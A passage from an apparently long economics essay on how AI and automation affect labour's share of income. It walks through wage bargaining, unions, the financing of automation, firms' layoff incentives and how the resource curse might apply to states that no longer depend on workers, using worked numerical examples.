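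Some criticisms apply to only one of the measures. ITIF's *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* points out that national accounts count as income the rent that homeowners would receive if they let their homes. Total rental income rose by 92% between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries rose by 68%. This helps explain the fall in employees' share of gross domestic income, but the BLS figure excludes owner-occupied housing.

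### Explanations for the fall

*The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a post by New York Fed economists on Liberty Street Economics, finds that almost the entire fall in the US labour share since the pandemic took place within industries. Little of it came from the economy moving from labour-intensive industries, such as healthcare, to industries that use more machinery. The share also rose at the start of the pandemic recession and fell during the recovery, much as it had around recessions before 2000.

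One possible reason for a fall within industries is market power, a firm's ability to charge more than it could if it had strong competitors. If the only bakery in a town raises its prices but not its wages, its labour share falls without any new machine. Another possible reason is technology that does work people used to do. In *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline*, a Boston Fed study from November, Garga and Olivei (2026) examine changes in labour shares across detailed industries between 2019 and 2025 to assess how much each contributed to the fall since the pandemic. They find that the fall was widespread, that technological change explains some of it, and that there is less evidence for a rise in market power on its own.

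The two explanations can overlap, because a firm with better technology may drive out its competitors and then raise prices. Garga and Olivei think this may still be happening. Their main result concerns technological change in general, including ordinary software and industrial robots, so it does not by itself establish that AI is the cause.

The Economic Policy Institute blames the fall in labour's share in the United States on weaker unions, a lower real minimum wage and other policy choices. The economist Brent Neiman replies that labour's share also fell in Germany and Japan, where unions or labour laws were strong, and that the decline was generally largest where computing and communications equipment had become cheapest. This is a good reason to doubt that weak American unions explain the whole decline. But a worldwide technological cause doesn't fit all the data either. Autor and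 Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, find that labour's share rose slightly on average in eleven other rich countries, including Germany and Japan, between 1995 and 2021.

The timing of the fall in labour's share is the best evidence that AI has played only a small part in it so far. According to DiSalvo and York, more than half of the increase in capital's share since the 1940s has come since 2000, and the largest jump was in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the productivity gains behind the record low also largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment. The record low is therefore not evidence of what AI will do to wages, but Daco sees no reason why labour's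 share should stop falling at 50%.

AI could lower pay before it takes over much human work. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that data centres are drawing investment away from housing and manufacturing. For the same investment, a factory or distribution centre employs far more people than a data centre, so the shift reduces demand for labour. Krugman expects slower wage growth but probably no mass unemployment. This resembles Trammell and Korinek's model, in which cheap robots draw investment away from the equipment people use.

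### Jobs and pay in occupations exposed to AI

AI has changed individual tasks much more clearly than the labour market. *AI Productivity and Labor*, a February 2026 review from the International Center for Law & Economics, reports that AI cut the time people needed for tasks by 15% to more than 50% in fields such as writing, programming and customer support. Most data through 2024 and 2025 showed little sign of job losses or falling pay across the economy. The effects that did appear were mostly among entry-level workers in occupations highly exposed to AI.

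Federal Reserve economists reach a similar conclusion with more recent data in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They completed most of their analysis in June and describe the effects on jobs as small and mixed, with some evidence of an effect on early-career workers and on a few narrow occupations. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, and the economists think most of the transition is yet to come.

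Beginners are the first to lose work, even though the review finds that AI improves their performance the most. This can happen because a firm with a fixed amount of work needs half as many trainees if AI lets each one finish four hours' work in two. The trainees it keeps become more productive, but it has fewer openings for people looking for a first job. The firm may also become less willing to pay for experience if beginners can do nearly as well.

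Evidence from local labour markets is less reassuring. In *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Huang (2025) finds that employment and wages fell more in the parts of the US where firms adopted more AI. This does not necessarily mean that AI reduced national employment. If jobs fall by 2% in a town that adopts AI and rise by 1% in a neighbouring town that buys its cheaper services, the gap is 3 percentage points, but the total might hardly change. Huang uses a model to estimate that, for each additional firm in a thousand that adopts AI, the national share of people in work changes by between −0.20 and +0.15 percentage points, depending on how much money AI saves. The study therefore supports the view that AI has already hurt workers in some places, but leaves open whether it has hurt workers overall.

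Employment figures also do not always show a fall in pay. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites a model in which technology that standardises tasks lowers wages without reducing employment. It describes the evidence on starting wages in exposed occupations as mixed.

AI use has grown quickly, but its effects on the labour market have been modest. Korinek and colleagues see two possible explanations. The effects may stay small, or the economy may be at the very beginning of a much larger change. Current data fit both.

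### How wages can rise while the labour share falls

As in Restrepo's model, pay need not fall when the labour share does, because the wage also depends on how much the economy produces:

average wage = labour share × output per worker

If output per worker is $100,000 and labour's share is 60%, the average wage is $60,000. If automation then raises output per worker to $130,000 and lowers labour's share to 50%, the average wage rises to $65,000. If output per worker rises only to $110,000 with the same fall in labour's share, the average wage falls to $55,000. With this fall in labour's share, output per worker has to rise by more than 20% for the average wage to rise.

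Autor and Kausik generalise this result. They prove that, in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labour share at which wages are highest depends only on capital per worker. When labour's share is above that level, automation that lowers the share raises wages. They estimate that labour's share is above that level in the US and eleven other industrialised countries, and that its decline accounted for about 16% of US wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

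These estimates are much less secure than the proof, because they depend on the units in which Autor and Kausik measure capital. In the simplest version of their formula, when the labour share falls by 1%, the wage changes by this percentage:

λ × ln(k) − 1

Here λ is the labour share, k is capital per hour worked and ln is the natural logarithm. With a labour share of 0.6 and $200 of capital per hour, the formula gives a wage rise of about 2.2%. If the same capital is measured in thousands of dollars, k is 0.2 and the formula gives a fall of about 2%. The result depends on the choice of units, which has no effect on the economy, so these estimates are weak evidence that further automation would raise pay.

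Autor and Kausik add that their result would not hold if labour's share fell because firms gained market power. A bakery that raises its prices produces no more bread, so its workers' wages buy less and they get nothing in return. Even when automation lowers labour's share, wages cannot keep rising until that share reaches zero, because the wage would then be zero too. The result is therefore no reason to expect high wages in an almost fully automated economy.

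### Scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues published their scenarios in September 2026 through the Anthropic Institute. Its parent company, Anthropic, has a commercial interest in how people see the technology. The scenarios are not forecasts, and the paper gives no probabilities for them.

In the model, the economy consists of a very large number of tasks, such as reviewing one contract or taking one patient's history. A person or a machine does each task, whichever is cheaper. The tasks are complements, like the links in Jones's chain. If the price of one task halves relative to another, firms use only about 41% more of it relative to the other, so they spend relatively less on it.

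People work either in cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs, or in all other occupations. AI can do or assist with work only in the first group. To build a scenario, the economists choose:

- the fraction of tasks AI affects
- how widely firms use it for those tasks
- how much it raises productivity
- how often it replaces people instead of assisting them
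- how many new tasks it creates for people

They also choose how hard it is for displaced workers to find jobs in other occupations and how slowly wages adjust. The table shows the results for 2030. The last row is the change in output multiplied by the change in labour's share.

| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
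| Labour share (60% today) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total pay compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.3% | −0.3% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15% a year. Yet workers as a whole earn about the same as they would have without AI, because nearly all of the extra income goes to the owners of capital. Pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Pay in other occupations is 34% higher than it would have been. For example, AI might speed up the design and permitting of new buildings, which would increase demand for construction workers.

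That 34% gain depends on machines being unable to do construction work. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. If robots could build houses too, displaced office workers would have no better jobs to move into, and builders would also face competition from machines.

The model also leaves out politics and government responses, so it cannot show whether workers would win a tax on data centres or the owners of capital would block it. It does not include the further job losses that could follow if unemployed people spend less. In the model, displaced workers who find a job in the other group immediately earn the same as everyone else there, so an accountant who becomes an electrician starts on an experienced electrician's wage. This probably makes the transition look easier than it would be.

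Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that economists who reviewed a draft disagreed about its scenarios. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so the muted data of 2026 cannot rule out any of them. Wage data are even less informative about an economy in which machines do nearly all work. In the earlier example of farming and repairs, the wage rose tenfold before AI could do repairs, then fell by 80% once it could. Data from before the drop would have shown a strong link between more compute and higher pay.

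### Early industrial Britain

Workers can also wait a long time for a share of the gains from new machines, even when employers still need their labour. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Allen calls this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory workers in the 1840s. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

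The later recovery in British wages may not be a good guide to the effects of AI, though people often cite it as a reason for optimism. Britain's new factories and railways, like looms, still needed people to run them, and future ones may not. Even if wages did recover as they did in Britain, many of today's workers would have retired or died before then.

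## What workers can withhold: labour, savings and spending

An employer will pay a person no more to do a job than it would cost to have a machine do it. Many people earn less than that, because the wage also depends on how well they could manage without the job and how hard they bargain. Workers can withhold their savings and spending as well as their labour. Somebody's savings have to pay for new machines, and somebody has to buy what the machines make.

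### Splitting the gain from a job

Economists often describe wage bargaining with a formula named after the mathematician John Nash:

w = b + β(c − b)

Here w is the wage, b is the lowest wage the worker would accept, given their outside option, and c is the cost of using a machine instead. The two sides together gain c − b by making a deal, and β is the worker's share of that gain. The formula gives the wage that maximises (w − b)^β × (c − w)^(1 − β), in which w − b is the worker's gain and c − w is the employer's. If β is 0.5, they split the gain equally. In practice, the side that can wait longer tends to get more. Where many employers compete for the same worker, they bid the wage up toward c, as in Restrepo's model.

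Suppose b is $10 an hour and β is 0.5. If the machine costs $30 an hour, the wage is $20, and each side would lose $10 an hour if they failed to agree. If the machine's cost falls to $12, the wage is $11, and each side would lose only $1. That cuts the worker's pay by 45% and the employer's loss from having no deal by 90%. If the machine costs $8, there is no deal, because the employer will pay at most $8 and the worker wants at least $10.

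A universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions, would raise b indirectly. People keep the payment whether or not they take a job, so it does not by itself make refusing a job more attractive than accepting it. But someone who can already pay the rent will usually want more money for giving up an hour of free time, and can spend longer looking for a better offer. An unemployment benefit raises b more directly, because people lose it when they start work.

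The table assumes that a UBI raises b from $10 to $14.

| Cost of the machine | Wage without the UBI | Wage with the UBI |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | $20 | $22 |
| $20 | $15 | $17 |
| $12 | $11 | No deal |
| $8 | No deal | No deal |

The UBI adds $2 to the wage wherever the two sides still reach a deal, but they reach fewer deals. A person whose replacement costs $12 no longer takes the job at $11. They are not worse off, since they could have taken it and preferred their free time. But their income then depends on whoever funds the UBI, and no employer loses anything when they stay at home.

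These examples hold b fixed while c falls, which is realistic if machines take over only one occupation. If machines become cheaper in every occupation, the next-best job pays less too. Workers then accept lower and lower wages, until they would do better living on savings, benefits or their families.

### When everyone stops work

The formula describes one worker and one employer. A group can have far more leverage than its members have separately, and a standard formula for output shows how much more:

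Y = K^0.4 × L^0.6

Suppose 100 machines and 100 workers together produce 100 baskets of goods a day. In a competitive market, the workers receive 60% of output, or 0.6 of a basket each. If one worker leaves, output falls by about 0.6 of a basket, so the owners lose almost nothing once they stop paying that person. If all 100 leave, output falls to zero. The owners would therefore pay no more than about 0.6 of a basket to keep one worker, but up to 1 basket each to keep them all.

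In the AGI economy that Restrepo describes, where people and compute add to output separately, 100 workers and 10,000 units of compute produce 10,100 baskets. If all the workers stop, the economy still produces 10,000. The 100 lost baskets are about 1% of output and equal the wages the owners had been paying.

The table compares stoppages of different sizes. It follows from the two formulas, assuming that anyone still at work keeps their old wage.

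| Workers who stop | Output lost before AGI | Owners' income lost before AGI | Output lost in Restrepo's economy | Owners' income lost in Restrepo's economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 0.6% | Almost none | 0.01% | None |
| 50 of 100 | 34% | 10% | 0.5% | None |
| 90 of 100 | 75% | 52% | 0.9% | None |
| 100 of 100 | 100% | 100% | 1% | None |

Before AGI, workers organise because the damage to owners grows much faster than the number of strikers. In Restrepo's model, everyone quitting together hurts owners no more than one person quitting, because wages add up to everything that human work contributes. This holds even if some supplementary work is done only by people. A single group of workers could cost owners more than the group's own wages if other people's work depended on theirs, but never more than the price of the compute needed to replace them.

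Restrepo's chapter similarly ends by saying that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, whereas with AGI "we would not be missed". The first formula gives a loss of only a third when half the workforce stops, but it assumes that the remaining workers can take over the idle machines. A hospital that lost half its nurses could not replace them with accountants, so Restrepo's prediction of collapse is probably closer to what would happen today.

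A sudden strike could also do some damage in the AGI economy, since it takes time to move compute from one job to another. But owners could prepare by keeping some compute in reserve, and in this example 1% of the total would be enough to replace every worker.

In economies between these two extremes, workers have some collective leverage, but it can shrink while their wages grow. This happens in Trammell's formula when the number of machines increases. A pay rise is therefore not evidence that workers have gained bargaining power.

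### Employers' power and the price of machines

The Economic Policy Institute, which blames policy rather than technology for weak wage growth, bases its case partly on the difficulty of changing jobs. Workers who move may have to find new childcare, a new commute and new health insurance, so employers can pay them less than they are worth without losing them. The same job can then pay any wage between b and c in the Nash formula, and institutions help determine which. Strong unions raise β, while low unemployment raises b by making another job easier to find.

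The institute argues that American policy has pushed pay toward the bottom of this range since 1979, partly because governments tolerated high unemployment for years at a time. Several facts fit this explanation better than the idea that automation held pay down. In the late 1990s, firms adopted the internet and productivity growth sped up, yet unemployment was low and most workers got healthy pay rises. Job losses from technology should also move people between occupations, but the share of employment that shifted between occupations fell from 13.4% in the 1940s to 6.3% in the 2000s. Since 2000, the employment rate of people who finished high school but not college has fallen sharply in the United States, but not in other rich countries that have the same technology.

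One of the institute's examples is the electronic recorder in long-distance lorries. Companies first installed it to check that drivers were getting enough rest. Some now use it to pay drivers only for the hours when the cargo is moving. Its records could also prove that a driver had spent nine unpaid hours queuing at a port. The institute suggests that if employers had tried to impose the recorder in the 1950s, the truckers' union, which was then much stronger, would have blocked it.

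This is a convincing account of a period in which firms needed drivers. But it concerns where the wage falls between b and c, and cheap machines narrow that range by lowering c. Suppose a new union raises β from 0.3 to 0.7, with b at $10 an hour. If c, the cost of replacing the worker, is $30 an hour, the wage rises from $16 to $24. If c is $12, the wage rises from $10.60 to $11.40.

The minimum wage becomes less useful for the same reason. The institute cites studies in which large increases often had no significant effect on employment, as we would expect where employers were paying much less than c. If a worker earns $12 an hour and would cost $30 to replace, a minimum wage of $14 raises their pay and the employer still has a good reason to keep them. If they would cost only $12 to replace, the same minimum wage leads the employer to replace them.

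The institute's other main remedy is for governments to keep spending high enough to hold unemployment down. This works when firms have to hire people to meet the extra demand. If machines can do the work for less, firms will buy or rent more machines instead.

In the institute's March 2024 report, Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer acknowledged that AI might be the technology that finally harms most workers, but they saw no evidence of it yet. The Economic Policy Institute (2026) gave the same advice in May: strengthen social insurance, make it easier to form unions and keep unemployment low. All three would help people whose work is still expensive to replace, which probably includes most workers today. The advice is therefore sound for now, but none of these measures raises c.

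### What union contracts on AI can do

Some unions are bargaining over how employers use AI. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that the NewsGuild, an American journalists' union, has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit rules on AI. A contract at ZeniMax, a Microsoft-owned video game company, requires AI to support workers instead of replacing them, and management has to negotiate before introducing new AI tools. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA won a rule that studios cannot replace actors with AI replicas without the actors' consent. When Politico introduced AI reporting tools without its union's permission, reporters forced the company into arbitration, and it dismantled the tools.

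The Politico case is a real victory but an easy test of workers' power, because the tools were inaccurate and the company lost little by giving them up. It would be much harder to keep out a reliable tool that halved the cost of running the newsroom. Actors are in a different position, because a studio that wants to copy a famous face needs permission that only one person can give. That permission could remain valuable however cheap AI becomes, but this does little for an unknown actor whom the studio could replace with an invented one.

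Few American workers have contracts like these. According to Axios, unions represented 11.2% of US workers in 2025. They represented about 36% of employees in education and libraries, but only 4.4% in computer occupations and 1.1% in finance, where much of the work is the kind AI does best.

In *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (Economic Policy Institute, 30 November 2026), Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders call on Congress to pass the PRO Act, a bill that would make it easier to organise. They argue that workers are in the best position to see how AI affects their jobs and what protection they need. This is a good argument for unions even where AI does not threaten to replace workers. For example, workers may know long before their managers that a scheduling system is making a warehouse dangerous.

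American unions can bargain with at most one company at a time, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank, so a unionised company fears that restrictions on technology will put it at a disadvantage. Wider membership would not remove this problem. For example, two call centres might each sell an hour of customer support for $25. One has a union contract that pays staff $20 an hour and forbids the company to replace them. The other switches to software that costs $8 an hour and cuts its price to $15, which still leaves it $7 an hour. The unionised centre would lose $5 an hour if it matched that price and would lose customers if it didn't, so the contract protects its staff only until the centre runs out of money or customers.

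The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition*, from October 2026, proposes agreements that cover a whole industry. These would stop one call centre from undercutting another, but would do less about a supplier abroad or a new company with no staff to bargain with. Workers would need a law to keep such companies out.

Strong unions can also help steer technology toward uses that need people. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* uses the German company Deutsche Telekom to illustrate how collective bargaining can support AI that complements workers' skills. German workers' strong legal rights make this easier. The approach also depends on a profitable way to combine people with AI. If AI alone does the work just as well for less, keeping people on costs the company money, and the union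 needs some way to make the company continue to employ them.

Contracts also expire, so a union that wins a ban on replacing its members with machines when the machines cost $30 an hour may have to renew it when they cost $8. By then, a strike would save the employer money. Workers who expect this could use their leverage now to get something they would keep, such as company shares or a large severance payment. A promise of future jobs is worth less to them because they may be unable to enforce it when they most need it.

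### Automation that pays for itself

Workers also supply some of the money that pays for automation, through pensions and bank deposits. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study when automation could do without it. Their model has three inputs: human labour, physical capital such as buildings, and "artificial labour", which does people's work but which investors can own and multiply. Each earns an income, and the recipients save part of it. The economy reaches what the paper calls breakaway when:

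saving from capital and artificial labour ≥ investment needed to maintain and extend automation

In the illustration below, people save 40% of income from capital and artificial labour, but only 10% of wages.

| Baskets a day | Before breakaway | After breakaway |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 50 | 30 |
| Income from capital | 30 | 30 |
| Income from artificial labour | 20 | 40 |
| Saving from wages | 5 | 3 |
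| Other saving | 20 | 28 |
| Investment needed | 24 | 26 |

Before breakaway, other saving falls 4 baskets short of the investment needed, so automation slows down unless workers save enough to make up the difference. After breakaway, automation could continue at the same pace even if workers saved nothing. Total income is the same in both columns, but breakaway happens because some of it has moved from wages, of which people save little, to artificial labour, of which they save more. Edhan and Hellman show that this can happen even when automation makes the economy less productive. If total income in the second column fell to 95 baskets with the same shares, other saving would be 26.6 baskets, still enough to fund the investment.

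Breakaway may not be permanent. In the simplest version of the model, the cost of automating another 1% of all tasks doubles each time the number of tasks left to people halves. If income from artificial labour does not grow fast enough to cover this rising cost, the economy again depends on workers' savings.

Breakaway also does not determine whether pay rises or falls. More artificial labour always adds to the saving that finances automation, but its effect on wages depends on the elasticity of substitution. This measures how far firms shift from people to artificial labour when artificial labour becomes relatively cheaper. If capital receives 30% of income, more artificial labour lowers total wages when the elasticity is above about 3.3 and raises them when it is lower. If artificial labour also receives half of the combined income of human and artificial labour, 10% more of it would lower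 total wages by about 1% at an elasticity of 10 and raise them by about 1% at an elasticity of 2.

Some people could also stay well paid as total wages shrink. A job with ten essential tasks still needs a person if machines can do only nine of them. If machines can do 99% of all tasks, and each job's tasks are chosen at random, about 10% of ten-task jobs still need a person. Edhan and Hellman find that total wages can fall toward zero while average pay in the surviving jobs rises. The people in those jobs would still have labour to withhold, whether or not anyone needed their savings.

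Workers' savings seem hard to use as a threat. Millions of people would have to stop paying into pensions together, and each would give up the returns. In the illustration, the owners could make up the shortfall by saving 48% of their income instead of 40%. Foreign investors might also supply the money. Selling shares would not withdraw anything from the economy, since somebody else would have to buy them.

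Investors might also stop relying on workers' savings before they have to. Edhan and Hellman assume that this money costs investors more than their own, and that cutting back on it quickly is expensive. Investors who expect wages to shrink therefore start cutting back early, while workers' savings are still worth using. If workers waited until automation had visibly weakened their position, they might already have lost this leverage.

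Edhan and Hellman classify saving by the kind of income it comes from, not by who saves it. If a nurse reinvests dividends from a robot company, that counts as saving from capital. An economy could therefore pass breakaway and still depend on ordinary people's savings, if they owned enough of the machines. Edhan and Hellman do not estimate how close any real economy is to breakaway.

### Firms that automate away their customers

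*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why companies may try to replace all their workers, despite the common argument that they cannot because nobody would be left to buy their products.

Their model describes an industry of identical competing firms. In one example, scaled here to a wage of $100 a day, the industry has seven firms and AI can do a worker's job for $30. A laid-off worker recovers 30% of the lost pay from a new job or benefits, so their income falls by $70. Because workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, each layoff reduces its sales by $35 a day. The seven firms share that loss equally, so a firm that replaces a worker with AI saves $70 a day and loses only $5 in sales.

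In the example, the extra cost of fitting AI into a job rises steadily from $0 a day for the easiest job to automate to $100 a day for the hardest. Each firm automates until this cost reaches $65, replacing 65% of its workers. If the firms could decide together, they would take account of the whole $35 and stop at 35%. Each firm would then make about $6.10 a day more per original job than with no automation. When they act separately, each makes only about $1.60 more.

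The firms can end up worse off than if AI had never arrived. Suppose AI costs $80 and is equally easy to fit into every job. Replacing a worker saves a firm $20, which is more than the $5 it loses in sales, so every firm replaces everyone. But the industry loses $35 in sales for each job replaced, so each firm ends up $15 a day worse off per job.

Firms automate even if they foresee this, because each does better by automating, regardless of what the others do. If the other six hold back, the seventh profits by automating, and if they automate, it cannot restore their former workers' spending by holding back. The problem is worst where there are many competitors. A single firm that controlled the whole industry would bear all $35 of the lost sales, while each of a thousand firms would lose 3.5 cents. Better AI also makes the problem worse, because each firm hopes to produce more and take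 customers from its rivals, but they cannot all gain customers this way.

A worker's leverage as a customer is the extra amount a firm would pay to keep them rather than use AI. In the first example, ignoring the cost of fitting AI into the job, the firm would pay slightly more for a worker because the worker's spending brings it some sales. It would pay up to about $31.60 instead of $30 if there were seven firms, but only about one cent more than the AI costs if there were a thousand. Workers who lose their jobs do spend less, but they can't use this to bargain, because almost all of the lost sales would have gone to companies other than the one that dismissed them.

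Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a UBI would add to sales but would not change firms' decisions, because each further layoff would still cost the firm $5. Lower wages would reduce the incentive to automate, but mostly by cutting the pay of people who kept their jobs to little more than the cost of the AI. They favour a tax on each automated job. In the first example, a tax of $30 would make each firm stop at 35%, because the tax and the firm's own $5 loss add up to the full $35.

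The paper concludes that workers could not achieve the same result by bargaining for severance pay, but that depends on the benchmark. Severance pay makes automation more expensive, so it also lowers the level of automation that would be best for the firms jointly, and the paper measures the gap from that lower level. Severance of about $32 a day for each automated job would bring automation down to the original 35%. The harder problem is that workers would need some other leverage to win severance from firms that could replace many of them at a profit.

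### Whether owners could replace workers as customers

The layoff trap's main weakness is its assumption about where the money goes. When a firm replaces a worker who costs $100 with AI that costs $30, its owners gain $70 and the AI supplier receives $30. In the basic model, neither spends any of it on the industry's products. In an extension, owners spend some of their profits there. The problem then disappears if they spend at least half of that $70, the same proportion as workers. If AI costs $80 instead, they would have to spend 175% of what they saved, which is impossible. But that calculation leaves out the $80 that goes to the AI supplier, whose staff and shareholders also buy things.

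Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reasonably expect owners to spend less, since rich people generally consume a smaller share of their income. But the money owners don't consume can still create demand if they invest it. Suppose workers used to receive and spend 60 of every 100 baskets' worth of income, and automation cuts this to 20. If owners spend the extra 40 on power stations and data centres, total spending stays the same but shifts from supermarkets to builders and chip makers. The model cannot include this shift because it has only one industry and one period.

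Owners might invest less if they doubted that anyone would buy the output. Spending could then fall across the economy, as in a recession. Governments can respond with relief packages. After Congress passed two, in December 2020 and March 2021, US unemployment fell from 6.7% to below 4% within about a year, according to the Economic Policy Institute. In an automated economy, the same measures could still restore sales even if they did not restore jobs.

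Firms in the basic model still sell everything they make, but the lost spending lowers their prices, so whoever still has money can buy more with it. The paper counts profits and wages in dollars, which leaves out this benefit. Its case that competition can lead firms to automate too much for their own good is therefore stronger than its case that this would make society as a whole poorer.

There is little sign of such a trap so far. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that the evidence would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs, and that layoffs have not yet reached the necessary scale. Capital's share of US income has recently risen, whereas the model predicts a fall if the trap had already taken effect. According to the paper, the most exposed industries are those with many competing firms and capable AI, such as customer support.

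Even if firms came to need more customers, they would not necessarily need workers. A government could restore sales by giving everyone a basic income, but firms would sell just as much if it spent the same money on weapons or bridges. People living on the payment would be customers while they received it, but they could not use their spending to keep it going.

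## Political leverage when states no longer depend on workers

A government that pays everyone a basic income can also stop paying it. The risk of this depends partly on what the government would lose by cutting people off. Today it would lose a great deal, because it needs citizens to pay taxes, work and serve in the army.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the state's need for people's work explains much of what governments do for them. They draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced the growth of responsive government to this need. A state that needed skilled workers had a reason to build schools, and one that needed motivated soldiers had a reason to extend political rights. The need also restrains dictators, since their police can refuse to fire on a crowd.

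If machines could supply the revenue, the work and the soldiers, governments would no longer need people for these things. They would not necessarily stop serving people, because voters could still remove them from office.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that most governments would stop. Their argument has four premises:

1. States and large companies look after ordinary people because it brings in taxes or profits, or because people can threaten their hold on power.
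2. Governments that live on another source of income, such as oil, have less reason to invest in their people.
3. AI that replaces workers would be a source of income like oil, because it takes enormous capital to build, a few organisations would control it, and it would earn money without many workers.
4. AI would also weaken people's ability to threaten those in power.

They conclude that states and companies will stop investing in people unless strong institutions prevent it.

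Automation could remove a government's financial reason to fund schools. Suppose twelve years of school cost a government $120,000 per child and raise the child's later earnings by $20,000 a year for 40 years. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $240,000, twice what it spent. If machines hold wages down so far that school adds only $5,000 a year, it gets back $60,000, half what it spent. A government that cared only about revenue would then close the school and build a data centre. Many parents would still want a human teacher for their children, but Drago and Laine argue that nobody in power would have a reason to fund the school.

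They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, so oil states have some reason to prepare their people for other work, and they still need human soldiers and officials. Competition between countries could make things worse, because a country that taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income might fall behind one that didn't.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By their figures, Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%. If other countries came to rely on taxes from AI companies to a similar degree, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

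The school example is exaggerated, because no democratic government cares only about revenue. Losing the taxes that workers pay would remove only one of the two reasons in the first premise, so the argument depends heavily on the fourth premise, that votes and protests would also lose their force.

### What oil does to governments

The resource curse is the harm that natural resource wealth can do to a country. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) finds strong evidence for one part of it, that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. A meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies found that oil reduced democracy. Between 1960 and 2008, no authoritarian country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became democratic.

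The usual explanation is that a ruler with oil money can cut taxes and spend more on public services and favours, so fewer people demand a say in government. A field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia supports part of this explanation. Taxation led them to monitor officials more closely, while a windfall did not.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, dispute the link between oil and authoritarianism. They argue that oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways earlier studies overlooked, such as history or culture. They followed countries over time, using data that go back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to block democracy.

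Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, analysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. As late as 1949, only four countries produced at least $100 worth of oil per person, so most of the two centuries contain little evidence about oil. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept most of the profits. Then governments across the developing world took over the industry. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

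This reply is convincing because it explains both why the long-run data show no effect and why an effect appeared when it did. It also suggests that oil does political damage when the profits go to the ruler. If private companies kept most of the profits from AI, a government would still depend on taxing its people, although the companies might have a lot of influence over it. A heavy tax on AI would give the government an income that did not depend on its citizens' work. The tax that paid for a basic income could therefore weaken the government's reasons to keep providing that income.

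Oil's effect on countries that are already democratic is much less clear. According to Ross, some studies find that oil makes democracies more stable, and others find no such effect. A few find that it stabilises rich democracies with strong institutions but helps break down poorer ones. Studies of local politics in countries such as Brazil, India and the United States find that windfalls help elected officials stay in office longer, which could mean either that voters are contented or that competition is weaker.

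Oil may even help democracy in very unequal countries. Ross cites an argument by Dunning that a government with oil money has less need to tax the rich, who then have less to fear from voters. This argument probably would not apply to AI, because its owners would be among the richest people in the country and would be the ones taxed.

### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway has invested its oil money in a public fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each citizen. The country had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and a critical press, long before it found oil. Drago and Laine accept that good institutions allowed Norway to escape the resource curse, but doubt that many countries could build such institutions in time. Norway also only partly tests their argument, because most of its revenue still comes from sources other than oil and its people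 still work.

Some dictatorships have shared their oil wealth too. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had the same autocratic ruler throughout. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, far below the regional average, while in Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109 and most people remained extremely poor.

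*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing the use of AI, wrongly cites Oman as a country where the resource curse leaves most citizens in abject poverty. Omanis gained better healthcare even though their government did not depend on taxing their work. Eibl and Hertog argue that this happened because rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

Drago and Laine doubt that rulers' fear of revolt would protect people once AI was advanced enough. Surveillance could reveal a plot early, and autonomous drones could defeat an uprising without soldiers who might change sides. A ruler who no longer feared a revolt could then withdraw concessions made under an earlier threat of one.

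### Why elites gave people the vote

The same problem arose in nineteenth-century Europe. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that rich elites feared a revolution that promises of money would not have prevented, so they gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them.

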